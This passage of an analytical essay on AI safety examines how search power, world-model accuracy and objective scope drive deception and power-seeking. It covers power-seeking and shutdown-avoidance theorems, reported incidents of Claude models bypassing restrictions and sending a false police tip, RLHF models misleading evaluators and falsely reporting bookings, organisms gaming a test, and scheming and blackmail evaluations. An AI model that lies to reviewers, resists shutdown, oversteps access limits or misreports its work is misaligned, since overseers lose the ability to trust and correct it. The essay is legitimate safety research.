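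An assistant that predicts the reviewer perfectly but has no information about the email log may choose a lie that somebody discovers a week later. If its world model also includes the log, it may drop the lie or choose a channel that leaves no record.

People are harder to predict than physical processes because they respond to the plan and to what they believe about it. Calculating the load a bridge can carry doesn't change that load. But if the reviewer learns that the assistant put the worst result in an appendix because reviewers seldom open appendices, the reviewer will open the appendix. To predict whether the plan will work, the assistant has to predict what the reviewer will suspect, which depends partly on how the reviewer expects an AI assistant to behave.

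Past data can therefore mislead. In economics, the Lucas critique holds that a policy based on an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites it as a relative of model exploitation. For example, reviewers might approve nine in ten reports that come with a note from a senior colleague. If an assistant starts producing such notes to get approval, reviewers will learn to ignore them, and the previously accurate figure will no longer hold.

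### How well current models predict people

Most of the evidence comes from asking language models to forecast the results of social-science experiments. They usually forecast a treatment effect, which is the difference a message or policy makes to people's average response. A planner must make similar forecasts to compare how people would act under different plans.

In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers and predict the effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as accurate as human forecasters. But correlation ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would leave it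 unchanged.

A year later Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. They said it could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that such claims quickly drew criticism, partly over what the model predicts. Training a language model on experimental responses does seem to improve its predictions for new studies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025). On studies left out of the training, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than before the training, and 13% better than those of the larger GPT-4o.

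The best recent test is in Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* To avoid testing models on results they might have read, Vivalt used papers whose results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models saw only the researchers' preregistered plans and had no web access. The table gives the mean squared error on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. Errors are measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of the outcome), so a mean squared error of 0.04 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.2 standard deviations.

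| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, every time | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Every model beat both simple rules, but the models after GPT-5.1 differed little. Some of the remaining error is chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. The models were also fairly good at judging their own uncertainty. Except for GPT-5.1, their 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. This matters for model exploitation, because a planner can more easily avoid relying on a bad prediction if its range is wide. Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast.

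Models are worse at predicting who will respond to a treatment than at predicting its overall effect. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, gave GPT-4o the profiles of real participants in foreign-policy experiments and had the simulated people discuss their decisions in groups. In five of six comparisons, the treatment moved simulated and human groups in the same direction. The researchers also tested 108 ways a personal trait might change someone's response. Six showed up clearly in the human data. The simulation reproduced none of those six and produced eleven that the human data didn't show. *The AI interviewer* cites a similar weakness in GPT-4, which reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

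A simulation can also give realistic answers and still be wrong about what changes people's minds. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small models on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries and 11 ways of encouraging climate action. The models predicted people's answers about as well as simple statistical methods did, but their errors on treatment effects were twice as large. They were least accurate about people's actions. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action among the human participants (0.11), but more strongly among one model's simulated participants (0.39). Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased the errors on treatment effects in eight of nine cases.

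Both studies used old or small models, so current ones may do better. A bigger limitation is that the participants had no reason to outwit the forecaster. The experiments mostly measure average responses to a fixed treatment, whereas the assistant has to deal with one reviewer, who may become suspicious halfway through. Averages are enough for a system that sends the same message to a million people. An agent in a conversation can also make up for poor forecasts by watching the replies and adjusting, as a robot does when it replans after each step. This works less well for lies, because a failed lie may make the reviewer suspicious of the next one.

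### Foreseeing harm and understanding what people meant

Accurate predictions about people also have good uses. The manager who asked for approval by Friday presumably wanted a sound report, and would be angry if the assistant got the signature by lying. An assistant with a poor model of people might miss this and take the request literally. It might also accidentally mislead the reviewer with a technically correct summary, because it failed to predict what most readers would infer. And if the faults could injure customers, the assistant has to predict those injuries before it can choose a plan to prevent them.

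But all of this knowledge is in *M*, and it affects the choice only through *U*. If *U* counts only the reviewer's approval, the assistant can correctly predict the manager's anger and the customers' injuries and still choose the lie, unless the anger or the injuries would prevent the approval. If *U* gives enough weight to what the manager meant, the same predictions lead the assistant to fix the faults. A better model of people therefore makes a system safer if its objective is good, and more effective at achieving its objective if that objective is bad.

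The risk of being caught is a partial exception, since it can keep even a system with a bad objective honest, like the second assistant in the opening table. This lasts only while the checks are good enough that a system that predicts them accurately still finds no gap to exploit.

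## Does a broader objective lead a system to gather resources and power?

The assistant that has to get a safety report approved by Friday could also try to obtain administrator rights over the approval system. Suppose the attempt takes time away from the report and lowers its chance of approval by 5 percentage points, but raises the chance for each later report by 2 points. If the assistant's objective covers only Friday's report, the attempt isn't worth making. If it also covers the next three reports, the attempt gains 6 points in total and loses 5, so the assistant tries to get the rights. The candidate plans and the predictions are the same in both cases.

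If the rights are easy to get and would let the assistant approve Friday's report itself, the assistant with the narrow objective also has a reason to get them. A narrow objective removes the reason to gather resources that would help only later or elsewhere, but not those that help with the current task.

### Horizon

A common way to represent a horizon is a discount factor *g* between 0 and 1. A point that arrives *t* steps from now counts as *g*ᵗ points today, so a system with a low *g* cares mostly about the near future. Take a resource that costs 1 point now and yields 0.1 points at every later step. The yield is worth

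> 0.1(*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …) = 0.1·*g*/(1 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.90 this comes to 0.9, which is less than the system gives up to get the resource. At *g* = 0.95 it comes to 1.9, so the resource is worth acquiring. The break-even point is about 0.91, but it falls to about 0.83 for a resource that yields 0.2 per step. How short a horizon must be to make acquiring resources not worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly they produce returns. As Carlsmith points out, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers and use them. A faster AI might.

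The effect is more abrupt if the system can spend the yield on more of the same resource. Its holdings then grow by 10% per step, and waiting one more step before using them multiplies their discounted value by 1.1*g*. At *g* = 0.90 that is 0.99, so waiting loses a little value and the system buys nothing. At *g* = 0.95 it is 1.045, so a fairly small increase in horizon is enough to make the system keep buying until there is nothing left to buy.

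### How much of the world counts

An early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares suggests that an objective covering less of the world would not necessarily do less damage to the rest. Thorstad (2024) sets out the model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into regions and gives an agent a score for the state of each one. The agent adds up these scores and can move resources between regions.

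Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes resources from a region if the agent is indifferent to what happens there, can extract more resources there than it spends, and could use the surplus to raise its score elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, but what happens there can change its score by at most *c* points, every optimal plan still takes resources from it when the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*.

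The paper illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 anywhere, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 in a region it cares about. Suppose it cares about only one region of 100 bits, 30 of which are already 1s. It needs 70 units of energy to change the rest, so it scrambles 70 of the 1s in regions it doesn't care about. If it cared about ten such regions, it would need 700 units, but there would be nine fewer regions that it treated purely as sources of energy. Caring about more regions therefore gives the agent more uses for resources, but also more things it would rather not destroy.

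Thorstad finds these results unsurprising. He says no theorem is needed to predict that he will grind coffee beans every morning, since he cares little for their welfare. He also points out that the designers choose the weights. If they give the region where humans live a high weight, the model predicts that resources will flow into it. That is a fair point, but it means people are safe in this model only if the objective covers them and gives them enough weight, so leaving them out of the objective doesn't protect them.

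### The Riemann hypothesis

In the bit universe the agent stops needing energy after 70 units, because its region is then full. The third part of scope is whether the objective has a point beyond which the agent needs no more resources. The best-known illustration of an objective without one is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computing hardware for the calculation, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a similar story in which the AI converts only the planet.

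An AI asked to settle a mathematical hypothesis has a very narrow subject, unrelated to people, money or land, but it can still have a reason to gather resources. Suppose it scores 1 if it eventually settles the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't, and it predicts a 90% chance of success with the computers it has and a 99.9% chance with a planet's worth. Its objective has no deadline and no penalty for using materials, so it chooses the planet's worth of computers. It may also keep building hardware after it finds a proof so that it can check the proof again, like the hypothetical AI that takes over the world to be more certain it has made its one paperclip.

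The outcome in the story depends on several things going wrong at once. If the AI had to answer by Friday, converting the planet would be useless, because the hardware wouldn't be ready in time. If the objective stopped rising at 99% confidence, the AI would still have a reason to raise its confidence above 90%, but not above 99%. An ordinary theorem prover couldn't convert the planet whatever its objective, because its candidate plans consist of proof steps, which don't move matter. Bostrom's AI can choose from a much larger range of plans. The story is therefore a good argument against inferring a narrow scope from a narrow subject, but it is weaker as a prediction about systems that prove theorems.

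### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom and others have argued that resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek them. This is usually called instrumental convergence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made one of the earliest attempts to formalise it, and Turner and colleagues later developed a more detailed theory.

They use a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. It has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a score. They study optimal policies, which amount to perfect search with a perfect world model, so only the objective varies. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

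> power(*s*) = (1 − *g*)/*g* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can get starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. If the agent can move freely among *n* states and stay in the best one, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for two states and 0.99 for 99.

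They then prove that agents tend to keep their options open, and that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid being shut down. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes available. So avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, including most of those unrelated to the game's score.

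The word "most" has a technical meaning here. An action is better than an alternative for "most" reward functions if, when the rewards of any reward function are reshuffled among the states in every possible way, the action is better in at least as many versions as the alternative is. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, "off", A or B, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. The general proof pairs the versions. Whenever "off" is best, swapping its reward with A's gives a version in which staying on is best, so staying on is best in at least as many versions as "off" is.

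Farsightedness matters because the extra options usually lie some way ahead. Suppose the agent can switch itself off for good, or walk through a corridor to any of 99 rooms and stay there. If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that staying on is optimal works out as

> (1 − *g*)/2 + 0.99*g*

An agent that counts only the next step compares "off" with the corridor, so it has a 50% chance of choosing the corridor. That chance is 94% at *g* = 0.9 and approaches 99% as *g* approaches 1. Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold for every discount factor, but only in environments where one set of options contains an exact copy of the other, a hard condition to meet. The more widely applicable results are about agents that care only about the long run.

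These results are weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The theorem about shutdown shows that an agent tends not to end up in any one particular state, and being off is one such state. By the same reasoning, a robot tends not to stay idle forever at one particular spot in a room. In some environments, seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with discount factors close to 1 tend to gather resources.

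A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. Its results require only that changing which outcomes the agent values would change what it does. This is true of any agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, so the results don't require perfect search. They still count how many reshuffled versions of an objective lead to power-seeking.

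### Goals that training leaves open

Developers train a system until it behaves well, which rules out many objectives, rather than picking a reward function at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the earlier result still holds after such training. They consider every goal that would have produced the same behaviour in training. The agent that ignored a coin and ran to the end of the level had learned one such goal, since the coin had always been at the end during training.

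If the agent then enters a situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training, its training doesn't determine how it values the states ahead. Their rewards can therefore be reshuffled without affecting its past behaviour, so the counting argument applies again. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent avoids shutdown for a share *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals, where *n* is the number of states that the agent can reach and return to often enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed 1. With nine such states, the share is 90%.

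The share grows with the horizon because more distant states start to count. If the agent can stay in a state once it gets there, that state counts at *g* = 0.8 only if it is at most 8 steps away. At *g* = 0.95 the limit is 59 steps.

Several of the theorem's assumptions make it more likely that the agent avoids shutdown. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, while other states can give theirs repeatedly, and no reward is negative, so the agent is never penalized for staying on. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal at random from all the compatible ones, and that the agent has a high discount factor. So the theorem describes what a farsighted agent would do, but gives no reason to expect training to produce one.

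*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce a misaligned goal of broad scope. An AI with such a goal would avoid bad behavior because it expects to be penalized for it, and the high rewards it received would strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. This is possible, but only if the broad goal appears in the first place and the AI understands its own situation well.

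### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks the theorems give little support to the fear that AI will take power from humanity. He separates three claims that people tend to run together:

- resources would help with a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of agents will pursue resources;
- they will pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control.

Only the third claim describes a catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems most directly support a version of the second claim, about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

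Thorstad's best objection is to counting reward functions. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we assign the moral values of these four acts in every possible order, helping ranks highest in only a quarter of the cases, but we can't infer from this what a decent person will do. Similarly, we can infer little about an AI whose designers chose its objective with some care from the number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs its own argument.

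He also imagines designers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, and so stay out, then the number of states was never what mattered and the original argument fails too. If the agent would go in, people have an easy way to get rid of dangerous AI.

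This seems right as a criticism of counting objectives, but it does much less to weaken arguments about a particular objective. An AI that maximises a company's profit over five years won't enter Dreamland, because it can't make a profit there, and it has a reason to avoid shutdown whether or not most other objectives would provide one. The discounting example doesn't rely on counting objectives either. Its conclusion is that an objective favours getting a resource if it keeps rewarding what the resource produces, and the horizon is long enough for those rewards to exceed what the AI gives up to get it. This conditional claim survives Thorstad's critique, but it covers only one incentive, which the AI's other goals may outweigh.

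*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes up Thorstad's challenge and reaches a similar middle position. It finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that the idea predicts much by itself, partly because it isn't always clear which of two options gives an agent more power. For example, whether $10 million or a patent is more useful to a company depends on what the company wants to do. According to the paper, instrumental convergence should predict more when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would be useful for nearly any goal. Thorstad's point about the bank still applies, because the agent may not like what it would have to do to gain that power.

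### Evidence from language models

There is little experimental evidence on whether a broader objective makes an AI gather more resources. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. It reports cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. This fits the theory, since making money is an open-ended goal and copies would help with it. But the study compared training methods, not objectives of different scope. A test of scope would give the same model a version of the job with a deadline or a target, such as $500 by the end of the day, and check whether it still tried to copy itself.

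The incidents that AI companies reported in 2026 are more informative in one respect, because the tasks were modest and the websites were real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
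- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, its term for when Claude can't complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

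Running commands on somebody else's server and reaching data behind a paywall are small-scale resource acquisition. The access was useful for the task at hand, like the administrator rights that let the assistant approve its own report, so a long horizon doesn't seem to be the reason. A model with a broad objective would also have reasons to keep the access after the task was over or to collect more than the task required.

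More serious incidents during cybersecurity tests show the same pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In a September assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given throughout. They hadn't tried to hide the evidence or work with other agents, and in some cases they had tried to stop. An AI that wanted power for later use would have had good reason to hide what it was doing.

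The models may have acted this way because they misunderstood their situation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in the test environments involved in the July incidents, Claude had been told it had no internet access. It may then have explained away evidence that the internet was real. That would be a failure of world-model fidelity, but it probably doesn't fully explain the incidents. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead with the attack.

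More of these cases happened because a system failed to respect a restriction than because its objective was broad, though sometimes the restriction was missing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and in one run it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nobody can list every website and form in advance. A model that gave some weight to the police and the victim's family wouldn't have needed a rule against submitting forms. So Haiku's objective may have covered too little of the world, like that of the agent that scrambles bits in regions it doesn't care about.

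Training seems to affect how much weight models give to restrictions. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much in the same cybersecurity simulations. The tasks had not become longer or broader, so their scope can't explain the difference. The scope of the model's own objective is harder to rule out, because the model may have learned to care about high scores in general instead of its current task.

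## Which part leads a system to deceive people?

The assistant that has to get a safety report approved by Friday will lie to the reviewer only if its search covers plans that involve lying, its world model predicts that the lie will work, and its objective scores the result above that of its best honest plan. Search power, world-model fidelity and objective scope can therefore each determine whether it lies.

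### A numerical example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is a lie, and one lie in ten is careful enough that the reviewer will probably never find out. Assume also that the assistant always has an honest plan available and, for now, that its world model is accurate.

| Plan | Chance of approval | Chance of later discovery | Score if only approval counts | Score if discovery costs 1 |
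|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest plan | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Crude lie | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Careful lie | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

If only Friday's approval counts, both kinds of lie score higher than the honest plan, so the assistant lies whenever its *n* candidates include a lie. That happens 63% of the time for *n* = 1,000, as before, and almost always for *n* = 10,000.

Widening the objective so that later discovery subtracts 1 point lowers the crude lie's score to 0.40, so the assistant prefers to be honest. But the careful lie still scores 0.83, and the assistant chooses it whenever it finds one. The probability of finding one among *n* plans is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 0.1% for *n* = 10, 10% for *n* = 1,000 and 63% for *n* = 10,000. Widening the objective has reduced deception about as much as considering a tenth as many plans would have, so considering ten times as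 many plans cancels the improvement.

The assistant also needs a fairly accurate world model to tell the two kinds of lie apart. If it wrongly predicts that every lie has a 50% chance of discovery, the careful lie scores 0.38 and the assistant stays honest however many plans it considers. If it wrongly predicts a 5% chance for every lie, the crude lie scores 0.85, so the assistant tells crude lies and the reviewer discovers half of them.

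A larger penalty for discovery deters more lies, but it may not deter all of them. The careful lie raises the chance of approval by 0.18, so with a penalty of 1 it is worth telling if the chance of discovery is below 18%. With a penalty of 10, the chance has to be below 1.8%. Lies that safe are rarer, but a larger search may still find one. Delay also weakens the deterrent. If the objective gives each week 10% less weight than the week before, even the crude lie is worth telling when discovery is at least nine weeks away.

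The objective could instead deduct 0.30 for lying, whether or not anybody finds out. Both lies would then score 0.60 or less, as would any safer lie. More search would favour plans that mislead the reviewer without counting as lies, such as moving the worst test result to an appendix.

A wider objective can also create a reason to deceive. Suppose the assistant notices a mistake in a report that the reviewer approved last month. Hiding it takes effort that lowers the chance of approval on Friday by 0.01, so an assistant whose objective covers only Friday's report has no reason to hide it. But if the reviewer learned of the mistake, the chance of approval for each of the next 20 reports would fall by 0.02. An assistant whose objective includes those reports gains 0.40 expected approvals by hiding the mistake. If being caught would lose it 1 expected approval, hiding the mistake is worthwhile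 when the chance of being caught is below 39%. A longer horizon makes later punishment for lying matter, but it also makes a good reputation more valuable, and a system can get one by concealing its faults.

### Organisms that played dead

A system that can try a deceptive plan many times doesn't have to predict whether the plan will work. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs by copying them with random changes and keeping the ones that do well.

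One of these researchers, Charles Ofria, was studying how such digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, Ofria's system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves until the test was over.

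Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line and deleting, during the experiment, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

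Ofria had a false belief about how fast the organisms copied themselves, and the organisms that caused this belief survived because of it. No organism had a model of Ofria or of the test, so world-model fidelity was close to zero. The deception came entirely from the search, which put many mutants through the real test and deleted the ones that failed.

A search can get around a check without predicting it only if failed attempts carry little penalty and the check stays the same for long enough. A training process that grades many thousands of answers allows this, but an assistant with one reviewer and one deadline gets very few attempts, so it has to predict what will get past the reviewer.

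### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people or a reward model rate highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then they gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program, and paid both groups more for correct verdicts.

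| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Model of verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests.

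In the most useful comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for winning approval. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that using approval as the objective caused most of the misleading behavior. That objective had a tiny scope, covering only one verdict on one answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found more blatant deception. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

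These conversations lasted only two turns. A traveller who discovers at the airport that there is no ticket can no longer lower the rating, so the lie doesn't reduce the score, just as the assistant's crude lie doesn't when only Friday counts. A longer horizon might have deterred the lie, though Williams and colleagues expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective. They tried conversations of up to 10 steps, but training was too unstable to settle the question.

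A model of people can let a system target harmful advice at the users who reward it. In another setting, with conversations resembling therapy, gullible users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, while other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the rest proper advice. If bad advice gained 1 point with a gullible user and lost 1 point with anyone else, giving it to everybody would lose 0.96 points per user on average, while giving it only to the gullible 2% would gain 0.02. Bad advice therefore raises the average score only if the model can tell the users apart, which it learned to do even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

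Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data by having another AI veto them. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in this weather. The veto removed the best deceptive plan but didn't change what the training rewarded, so the model learned the next best one.

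In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated competitions for customers, votes and attention. Training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Both studies used simulated audiences, so these figures don't predict what would happen with real people, but Wen and colleagues' results make it harder to dismiss the effect as an artefact of simulation.

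### Trained habits and planned deception

None of this shows that the models planned to deceive anyone at run time. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading somebody would advance it, and chooses the misleading output for that reason. Otherwise the paper calls it behavioural, meaning a side effect of training. A model that falsely reports a successful booking may just have learned to produce such reports after booking errors. This is amortised search, because the search that found a lie that works happened during training, and the model stores the result.

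False reports also occur outside training experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory deployment in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with autonomous agents that had email and could run commands. In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't. A reader can't tell from the reports alone whether the cause was a mistake, a trained habit or a planned lie.

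A model's written reasoning doesn't establish which part leads it to deceive people either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the conversation. A more reliable method is to change only what the model would gain by lying and check whether it lies more.

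### Whether the lie can work

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 language models in simple two-player games, using prompts that never mentioned deception. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss. The model chose option A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice. In one version, the other player had yet to choose, so a false message could change the outcome, while in another the other player had already chosen, so a false message could not.

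Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often when the message could still have an effect. The rewards and options were the same in both versions, so the difference depends on the model correctly predicting whether its message matters. This is a modest example of world-model fidelity leading to deception. Reminding the models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in eight of them and eliminated it in GPT-4.

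Models that did better on reasoning tests were more sensitive to whether lying would help, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. Two models trained to reason at length misreported their choices much more often than similar models without that training. But as in the chess experiment, the models' training differed in other ways too.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) varied how long the same model reasoned and found the opposite, that longer reasoning generally made models more honest. They presented dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as correcting a manager's mistaken praise and losing a raise. The models had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option, with no reasoning or after up to 64 sentences of it. They were less honest when honesty meant a larger loss.

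This is good evidence against the idea that more thinking always produces more deception. It doesn't test search power, though, because the question already contained both options, so even a model that reasoned for 64 sentences didn't have to find a new way to lie. Yuan and colleagues also found that the deceptive answers were less stable than the honest ones, and often changed when the model answered again. That should make deception rarer in a system that gives its first answer. It offers less protection if the system draws many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because a single deceptive answer among them may be the one it keeps.

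Even lies that raise the score needn't be deliberate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that in games where players make public promises, most models broke theirs for a better payoff without any sign in their reasoning that they had noticed.

### Goals and hints

Other experiments put models in realistic jobs and test for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of their developers or users. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues published tests in which models reasoned explicitly about deceiving people. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to the emails of a fictional company that was about to replace them or change its direction. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the models often acted against the company and sometimes used blackmail.

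*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry used blackmail in tests. This is only indirect evidence about deception, because blackmail doesn't require anybody to hold a false belief. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests. Its newer models are more capable, so greater capability evidently doesn't make the behaviour inevitable, though these models may also have become better at recognising a well-known test.

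In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) criticise both sets of tests because each scenario combines several possible causes. They wrote 400 scenarios that let them switch each cause on and off separately. With nothing added, four models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases. Pressure, such as a threat to end the agent's contract, added 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal raised the rates to between 74% and 81%.

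The goals differed from the ordinary task in more than their length, so this is weaker evidence that a long horizon leads to deception than it looks. One goal, given to an AI security auditor at a bank, was to make the bank dependent on the auditor so that it would stay in use. A fairer test of horizon would include a long-term goal that the bank shares, such as keeping its systems secure for ten years. Ruan and colleagues also kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

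The scoring is another weakness. An AI judge decided which transcripts showed scheming, and one of its criteria was pursuing a long-term objective beyond the user's task, so a model that followed the added goal already met part of the definition. In a comparison with human annotators, the judge caught every case of scheming, and 83.03% of the transcripts it flagged were real cases. Its overall accuracy was also 83.03%, which is possible only if it flagged every transcript in the comparison. The judge cleared many transcripts in the main experiment, but the comparison gives no evidence that those decisions were correct.

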